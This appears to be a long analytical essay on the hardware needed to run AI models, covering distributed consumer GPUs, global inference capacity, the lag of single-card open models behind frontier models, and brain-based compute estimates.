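Twenty gaming computers connected over the internet, each with a 32 GB card, have 640 GB of memory between them, enough for the 590 GB version and some cache. The cards would take about 9 milliseconds in total to read the 16 GB needed for one token, but network delay would add far more. If each message takes 30 milliseconds to reach the next computer, a token needs 0.6 seconds to pass through all twenty, and the user gets fewer than two tokens per second. Splitting each layer across the computers instead would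 take nearly four seconds per token.

The group could still serve many people at once. With twenty conversations in progress, one at each computer, it would produce about 33 tokens per second in total, and larger batches would raise that. Long prompts would cause delays. An 8,000-token prompt produces 115 MB of data at 14 KB per token, which takes nine seconds to pass on over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second. If one computer drops out, the model stops until a replacement has the missing layers, and downloading those 30 GB of weights at the same speed takes 40 minutes. Scattered hardware is thus tolerable for running many slow copies but poor for running one fast copy, which matters for scenarios in which models run outside their developer's control.

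### How much the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI estimates that the world had the capacity to run a model like K2.6 at 0.5 to 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, the same as its estimate for all 48,000 racks. At 35 tokens per second per copy, that is 14 million to 570 million copies running at once, depending on the length of the prompts. Divided equally among everyone on Earth, it would be 150,000 to 7 million tokens per person per month.

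These racks account for about 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured in FLOP/s. If the other chips were equally good at inference, the total would be two and a half times as high, but many of them are older and less suited to it. However, the estimate also assumes that every rack runs K2.6 all day, with none left for training or other models, which raises the total.

Actual use is hard to compare with this because nobody publishes the mix of large and small models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process around 5 billion tokens per second, most of them presumably in prompts. It also extrapolates from heavy users at Meta, whose employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and at Apple, where some engineers may spend up to $300 a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used that much, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output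 tokens per second. The racks couldn't meet the upper end of that range with 128,000-token prompts.

Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Its later figure of 4.6-fold comes from the Inference Performance Index, which *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced in November 2026. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. This workload is much closer to how agents work than reading a long prompt from scratch.

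One GB300 chip counts for as much as eight H200s on this index, although it has only about twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Sharing a single set of weights among 72 chips helps explain the difference. On a server with eight H200s, K2.6's weights take up 500 GB of the 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves 78 GB per chip for caches. A GB300 rack has 280 GB per chip left. Faster links and better support for low-precision arithmetic also contribute to the difference.

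The 4.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026 has a 90% uncertainty range of 4.2 to 5.1. By then, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up about 73% of the capacity but only half of the arithmetic power. The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. In the one reported check, GB300 chips running Kimi K3, K2.6's successor, produced about half the output that the index's method predicts.

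Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year before, which is less than the growth in total capacity. The next generation, Vera Rubin, should offer only about 2.2 times as much capacity per chip as the GB300. Sales measured in plain computing power have grown even more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

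Memory also limits how many AI chips the industry can make. These chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right next to the processor. It is so scarce that Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use its expected shipments to forecast how many AI chips manufacturers can produce through 2027. During such a shortage, a faster processor helps little if it comes with no more memory, while a model with a smaller cache or fewer bits per weight gets more work out of existing memory. The shortage may also make a desktop workstation with 512 GB of memory more expensive or harder to find, because the same few manufacturers make both high-bandwidth and ordinary memory, and factory space used for one is unavailable for the other.

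### Closed models and larger open ones

Whether the leading closed models need more hardware than K2.6 is largely guesswork, and Epoch AI's best evidence is price. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as K2.6, while GPT-5.4 mini cost about the same. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps half of its price as profit and Moonshot AI almost none, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6 and that GPT-5.4 mini is probably smaller.

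On those assumptions, a GPT-5.5 token costs OpenAI 3.75 times as much as a K2.6 token costs Moonshot AI. If cost were proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion. This estimate is unreliable because the companies use different chips, batch sizes and software, and the profit margins are guesses. It also gives no estimate of the total number of parameters, which determines whether a model fits on a machine. Speed is also a poor guide to a model's size. GPT-5.5 and K2.6 both ran at around 35 tokens per second when Epoch AI checked, but operators can choose a speed by changing how many users share each machine.

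Larger open models have appeared since. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both have 1.6 trillion parameters (Reuters, *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*). Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 (杨, 2026, *月之暗面开源 Kimi K3 模型，2.8 万亿参数*). The company ranks K3 behind the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

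| Model | Total parameters | Weights at half a byte each | B200 chips to hold them | 512 GB workstations to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 5 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 8 | 3 |

These are minimums that leave out scaling factors, caches and everything else in memory, which can add a lot, as they did for K2.6. K3 would still take up only about a tenth of the memory in a GB200 rack. It wouldn't fit on a server with eight H200s, even at 4 bits. That may partly explain why NVIDIA claims that a GB300 rack produces up to 80 times as much output per megawatt as such servers when both run K3, but only up to 15 times as much with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In about three months, the best open model went from almost fitting on a single workstation to needing three.

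## How far a single gaming graphics card trails the best models

Kimi K2.6 is far too big for a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, so the card's owner has to use a much smaller model. In a study Epoch AI published in August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card scored about as well as the best models of any size had 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500.

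### Which models fit, and how Epoch AI measured the lag

Somala and Emberson counted a model as fitting if the card's own memory could hold all its weights at 4 bits, plus the KV cache and some working space. For a model with 40 billion parameters, that comes to:

- weights: 40 billion × 0.54 bytes = 21.6 GB
- KV cache for a text of 8,000 tokens: 7.1 GB
- other software: 2.1 GB

The total is 30.8 GB, which just fits on an RTX 5090. The limit for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, was set at 28 billion parameters.

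The cache estimate is high for 8,000 tokens, at 0.87 MB per token, nearly seven times what Llama 3 8B needs. But reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that at 20,000 tokens the cache would take about 16 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters.

The study used four measures of ability:

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
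| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

For each measure, Somala and Emberson plotted the top scores against release dates and fitted one straight line to the small models and another to the best models of any size. They then took the average distance between the lines. The first three results aren't independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests.

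In July 2025, the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, in December 2024. The two models were also within two points of each other on MMLU-Pro and the Artificial Analysis index.

Graphics cards with more memory explain part of this. EXAONE has too many parameters to meet the study's limit for an RTX 4090, and the best GPQA-Diamond score among the models that did meet it was 68.9%. Epoch AI also credits distillation and the growing scale of open-weight models.

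### The best small models of 2026

Nanbeige4.3-33B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B lead Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes up 14.6 GB. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,790 GB per second, so it can run the model at up to about 120 tokens per second for one user, which is fast enough for most purposes. Alibaba released a newer model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, according to Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026).

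Qwen3.8 27B scores remarkably well for its size. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) notes that its score of 52 equals that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and is one point below that of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. By this indirect comparison, Qwen3.8 27B was about five months behind in August. The best closed model in yaroslavvb's June data, Claude Fable 5, was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2.

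The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives longer lags for earlier models of this size. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Small model | Released | Score | Leading model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini (136.6), September 2024 | 10.8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1 (142.7), December 2024 | 15.5 months |
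| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), March 2025 | 12.5 months |

These lags are imprecise. The 90% interval for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B runs from 142.1 to 148.0, which corresponds to a lag of 10 to 16 months.

The measured lag depends even more on the choice of index. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Gemma 4 31B as comparable to GPT-5, which was then eight months old, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. On Epoch AI's index, Gemma is more than seven points below GPT-5, and its lag behind the best models is nearly twice as long.

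That makes Qwen3.8 27B hard to judge. The larger models with similar Artificial Analysis scores, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna, score 152.0 and 156.2 on Epoch AI's index. If Qwen3.8 27B is as capable as they are, it has passed GPT-5 (150.0), the best model of a year earlier, and is six to ten points below Claude Fable 5 (162.5), the best in August 2026. That would mean the best small model has gained 7 to 11 points since April, while the best models overall gain about 14 a year. Small models may have improved that quickly, or Qwen's developers may have prepared it unusually well for the tests that Artificial Analysis uses.

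### Why open-weight models in general are closer

Some estimates of the lag are shorter, but they cover open-weight models of any size. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. It averaged six months under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the other model's.

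The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

These figures measure how soon anyone can download a model with an ability that was once available only through a company's service. They don't measure how soon a gaming computer can run a model with that ability, because the models that set these records are very large. GLM-5.2 would need the memory of 13 RTX 5090s for its weights alone.

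On Epoch AI's index in April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, about level with GPT-5 Pro from six months earlier. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which fits on a single card, was about level with a model from a year earlier, so the single-card limit added roughly six months to the lag.

### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The best evidence is *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong that covers open-weight models in general. For each of 17 benchmarks, it sets a series of threshold scores and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each threshold. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on eight with private questions.

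The simplest explanation is that some developers train on the public questions or on very similar ones. But the private benchmarks also have problems. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some of these companies' software makes the models perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private FrontierMath problems, which could make closed models look better than they are.

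A lag of about a year is a better estimate than six months, at least up to the spring of 2026. Somala and Emberson found a lag of 6 to 7 months on tests, but this would grow to 11 to 13 months if small models fall as much further behind on private questions as open models in general do. That is close to the 12.4 months they found on LMArena, where users ask their own questions, and to the 2026 lags on Epoch AI's index.

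GPQA-Diamond has also become less useful for telling models apart. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, scored 81.7% in a comparison published in *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026). GPT-5 had scored 85% seven months earlier. Once the best models are near the top of a test, small models can get similar scores without being nearly as capable.

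Quantisation also makes the gap harder to measure. Somala and Emberson took their scores from leaderboards and developers' reports, which may not reflect the 4-bit versions that fit on a gaming card. Google advertises that Gemma 4 31B runs at 16 bits on an 80 GB H100, but HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* notes that owners of gaming cards have to use quantised versions that lose some performance. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggest that this loss could be larger for models that are heavily overtrained, as most small ones are.

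### Facts and long tasks

A small model can store fewer facts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained, and tested how much each model could recall. With enough repetition, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Storing each weight in 8 bits made no difference, but storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

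At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters can hold at most 54 billion bits, or 6.8 GB, of facts. A trillion-parameter model could hold 37 times as much. Better training can help a small model use its space well, but it can't raise this limit. Test scores show the same pattern. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 27B beats an older Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on some programming tests but loses to it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

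For many uses, a model can partly make up for this by looking things up on the web or in files on the same computer. The difference will be more noticeable when the model is used offline, or on a subject where it can't come up with useful search terms.

Long tasks may be a more serious weakness. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time completes 13%. A benchmark of short questions would show the two models only one point apart.

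AISI's results fit this pattern. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long one. AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether the models lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of the plan.

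METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong analysis, METR gave Kimi K2 a figure of 58 minutes in November 2025, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February of that year. These open models are all many times too large for a gaming card, and there seem to be no comparable results for smaller ones. Small models probably do no better on long tasks than large ones from the same period, but how much worse they do is unknown.

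Another commenter, who has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 27B, sometimes prefers to program with Qwen, the smaller model, because having to supervise it closely keeps them familiar with the code. This is a real use for a home model, but it is very different from leaving the model to work alone for a day.

### Is there a minimum size?

If models keep getting better at every size, a gaming card could eventually run something very capable. Whether that can continue depends partly on how small a model can be before its general abilities collapse. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family gives a rough idea, because the company released it in six sizes between September and November 2024, and these differ mainly in their number of parameters. These are their scores on Epoch AI's index:

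| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 32 billion | 119.2 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 |
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 |

As models shrink, ability declines gradually at first and then faster. Going from 32 billion to 14 billion parameters lowers the score by about three points, while going from 1.5 billion to 0.5 billion lowers it by fifteen. The smallest model's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 63 to 99. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also implies that a model needs a minimum size to reach any given level of loss.

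But both of these describe a particular way of training, and developers have repeatedly found better ones. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 117.0 in April 2024, more than Llama 2 70B had nine months earlier. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion, passed GPT-4's original score on the index 21 months after GPT-4's release. If Epoch AI's figure is right, GPT-4 was about 120 times larger than a model needs to be to match its abilities on the index.

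Osman cites a study of 51 open models which found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. At that rate, GLM-5.2's abilities would fit into 40 billion parameters in September 2027, about 15 months after its release. Osman forecasts that a model of that class will run on a single RTX 5090 in late 2027, and he calls this conservative. Yet Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2's score on Artificial Analysis' index within two months of GLM-5.2's release. I would be wary of concluding from one index that the forecast has already come true.

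The halving can't go on indefinitely. After seven years, it would put GLM-5.2's abilities into about 44,000 parameters, fewer than one per token in a typical model's vocabulary. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about 11 kilobytes of facts, or a few pages of text. So there must be a minimum size for any broad set of abilities, but the evidence doesn't yet show what it is, or whether the most capable future systems will need more than a gaming card can hold.

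### Reaching a level is not catching up

The evidence suggests that models running on a gaming card will match today's best models in about a year, as far as benchmarks can measure their abilities. It doesn't show that gaming cards are catching up, because the best models keep improving in the meantime. Those models' scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 14 points a year, so a steady lag of one year means a steady gap of 14 points.

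In fact, the gap in points has grown. The table compares the best models that Epoch AI had scored at the end of each month:

| Date | Best model for one card | Best model of any size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B (122.4) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 7.6 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 (131.0) | o1 (142.7) | 11.6 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b (136.8) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 13.2 |
| April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (145.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 16.7 |

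Epoch AI's index leaves out some good small models, such as EXAONE 4.0, so the real gaps may have been smaller. Qwen3.8 27B may also have narrowed the gap since April. One result in the 2025 study did suggest that small models were catching up. On LMArena, they were gaining 125 points a year and the best models 80. They were about 80 points apart in August 2025, so the gap would close in less than two years if both rates held. But results on Epoch AI's index since then don't show the two converging.

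Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any ability of the best models is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the study compares average test scores, and a small model can match an older one on average while lacking a particular ability, such as carrying out a long cyberattack. Companies also don't release all of their best models, so the lag behind the unreleased ones is longer. The lag would also grow if the companies that publish capable small models stopped doing so.

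Some uses require only a fixed level of ability. A model that is good enough to help with a certain crime stays good enough when better models appear, so a one-year lag gives everyone else about a year to prepare before such a model can run on a gaming card. In competitive uses, such as trading against other companies' AI systems or defending a network against them, the card's owner stays about a year behind however long they wait.

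## What the human brain suggests about the hardware needed

Test scores show how small today's models can be for a given ability, but not how small a future system could be. The human brain offers some evidence about that, since it can do original science yet fits inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. The computation it performs must therefore be enough for human-level intelligence. If researchers could measure that computation, they would know how powerful a computer needs to be to do the same work with the right program.

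The human brain can show how much computing power is enough to do what it does, but not the minimum needed. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the problem to building a bridge. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the bridge is made of steel, someone first has to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. Estimates based on the brain need a similar conversion because brains aren't made of chips, and much of the disagreement is about this conversion.

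### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, because engineers had already programmed robots to do something similar. His estimate, from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, has three steps:

- The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times per second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
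- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction. Better software has since greatly reduced the computing power that chess requires. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, guesses that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play better than any human. By comparison, a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses,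 the connections between nerve cells.

The last step in Moravec's estimate, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is also uncertain. He had earlier scaled by the number of neurons instead of by size, which gave him 10¹³ operations per second, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Carlsmith finds that reasonable scaling factors range from a thousand to a million, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. He also points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, although Carlsmith has little confidence in them.

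Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He was roughly right about speed. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, converts his estimate to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. But his memory estimate was one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 TB, and the RTX 4090 has 24 GB, about 4,000 times less. He had expected speed and memory to keep growing together, as they had since the first electronic computers, but graphics cards gained speed much faster than memory.

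### Carlsmith's count of spikes and synapses

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the answer. He gives most weight to the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's signals. This method is based on the idea that a process inside a cell matters to what a person can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's biology.

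Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the next neuron more or less likely to produce a spike of its own. Carlsmith's main calculation is:

- synapses in the brain: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- spikes arriving at each synapse per second: 0.1 to 1
- spikes through synapses per second: 10¹³ to 10¹⁵
- computation for each of these: 1 to 100 FLOP
- total: 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

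One FLOP is enough for a simple model in which each spike adds to the next neuron's total. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications. The model also has to compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The brain also learns by changing its synapses, and it uses other signals, such as slow chemical ones. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of its processes are slow, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects the other signals to add little, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly related to what the brain can do.

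Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The requirement could be lower if many neurons do redundant work, or higher if single neurons are very complicated. For example, one detailed model of a neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

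Grace lists some higher estimates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. The last column below divides each figure by the RTX 4090's arithmetic speed, ignoring memory:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | about 10¹⁴ | 1 |
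| Carlsmith, from spikes and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.1 to 1,200 |
| Carlsmith, from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1 to 3,600 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 120 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 12,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating the cells' electrical behaviour | 10²² | 120 million |

The highest figures are for simulating a brain's cells in detail, which may take far more computation than doing the same intellectual work by other means. Carlsmith's own range also isn't enough to identify a suitable machine, because he assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs.

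### Byrnes's case for a single gaming computer

Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method to argue for a much more specific conclusion. He asks what hardware could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that the method for building one has been widely known for about three years, so that researchers have had time to make it efficient. On those assumptions, he gives these probabilities:

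- 75% that a gaming computer with one RTX 4090, on sale in January 2023, could run it at human speed
- 85% that a top gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster

He narrows Carlsmith's ranges first. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, and 0.1 spikes per second a better one than 1. Together these give 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second, and he allows for up to 10¹⁴. He then uses 1 FLOP per spike, because synapses do little more than simple logic in one model of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) that he finds plausible.

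Next, Byrnes argues that a program needn't imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. If programmers understood how the brain learns, they could write the same method directly for a chip. He thinks this would reduce the computation by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify the number.

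In December 2025, he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who tried to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to get games to run at normal speed on a 3,000 MHz computer, but less exact programs had already run the same games well on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s. Exact imitation can therefore take about 100 times as much computing power as a good approximation, though we can't infer from this example how much of the brain's detail is safe to leave out.

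Byrnes sets a very conservative upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly above the RTX 4090's advertised speed. The margin is wide, since applying his factor of 100 to his range would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, but it depends on his assuming 1 FLOP per spike. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argues for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Without the discount for better programming, that speed would require 1,200 RTX 4090s.

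### How much information the brain stores

A gaming card also needs to have enough memory. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information, far less than Moravec's 100 TB. He reasons as follows:

- At least 10% of the cortex mainly stores things that a large language model also knows, such as vocabulary and facts.
- GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 GB and would still know about 100 times as much of this material as any person.
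- That part of the cortex therefore stores about 1 GB, and the whole cortex about 10 GB.

As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about 10 GB, and Byrnes thinks that rate is if anything too high.

On this estimate, the brain stores only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests this is because synapses calculate as well as store information. A brain may need 1,000 synapses to use one piece of information in 1,000 calculations, while a computer can store it once and read it 1,000 times. For example, each small part of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect edges, whereas an image-recognition program can use the same few weights for every part of a picture.

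A reader pointed out that a man named Kim Peek had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, those books would take up 9 GB before compression. In June 2024, Byrnes said that his 10 GB limit now felt "pretty shaky" and that he was more comfortable with 100 GB. He didn't change his probabilities, because he thought they already allowed for an error of that size.

The revision matters more for the hardware than Byrnes suggests. An RTX 4090 can hold 10 GB but not 100 GB, so the computer would have to keep most of the larger amount in its main memory, which on an ordinary PC is about ten times slower than the card's. A program can also need more memory than the amount of information it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits of knowledge per 8-bit parameter, and at that rate 10 GB of knowledge would take up 40 GB.

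Byrnes's argument about bandwidth is more convincing, as long as the information fits. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all 10 GB 100 times per second. He thinks human thought probably needs much less than that, because people don't constantly search their whole memory. Someone may look at a painting and not think of a similar drawing until a friend mentions it. If most memories stay dormant until something brings them to mind, a computer could leave most of its stored information unread, as a mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token.

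Another reader objected that the estimate assumes what it needs to prove, namely that a language model from 2022 already stores everything needed for human-level use of language. Such a model might lack something that takes up a lot of storage. Byrnes replied that people do better than such models mainly because they can work out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributed to how people learn rather than to how much they have stored.

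### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, who has written extensively about the efficiency of the brain, accepts 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as a good estimate. But he thinks Byrnes is wrong to compare it directly with a graphics card's FLOP/s, for three reasons.

First, graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense arithmetic, which multiplies large tables of numbers using every entry. The brain's circuits are sparse, because each neuron connects to only a few of the others nearby. A dense table would need an entry for every possible connection, and most entries would be zero. Cannell estimates that representing 10¹⁴ synapses this way would take 10¹⁵ entries. Updating them all 100 times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived, would require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

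Second, a card running a single mind would spend most of its time waiting for memory, as it does when it runs a language model for one user. If each operation needs about one byte from memory, 10¹⁴ operations per second require a bandwidth of 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which is that of 100 RTX 4090s. Holding 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take more than 4,000 of the cards.

Third, Cannell argues that compressing the information wouldn't solve the problem, because compressed information takes more computation to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its weights to work out the colour of a single point. A larger index of the same scene can find the point in a few steps. So even if the brain's knowledge could fit into 10 GB, an efficient program for using it might be much larger.

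Byrnes answers the first two objections by arguing that a program doesn't need one simulated connection for each synapse. He had a similar argument with an engineer who designs chips for running AI. The engineer calculated that copying the brain's connections would take 68 TB of memory, or about 960 Nvidia A100 chips costing $24 million. But the engineer also expected researchers to find something better than a copy of the brain. Byrnes asked why the better version should still need 68 TB.

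Byrnes answers the third objection by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If the brain used so many synapses to save computation, it should need much less computation than GPT-3 for a similar amount of thinking. He assumes that the parts of the cortex that handle language do 10¹³ FLOP/s and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, or 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so by these figures GPT-3 is ten times more efficient than the brain.

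That figure for GPT-3 is too low. By the usual rule of 6N, a forward and backward pass takes about 10¹² FLOP, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of about three. Cannell also thinks the brain may do only a tenth as much computation as Byrnes assumes, which would make the brain about three times more efficient than GPT-3. The inputs are too uncertain to say which is more efficient. But in either case, the brain saves too little computation to explain why it has a thousand synapses for every bit Byrnes thinks it stores.

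Another explanation for the extra synapses, from Cannell, is that they help the brain learn from less data. He estimates that the language areas learn from at least 100 times less text than GPT-3 did, and with less total computation. Byrnes has since accepted that spare capacity is important for learning. He compares it to keeping track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case one turns out to be right. But he thinks the brain does this less than 1% of the time, so he doesn't expect it to add much to the hardware an AGI needs while it is working.

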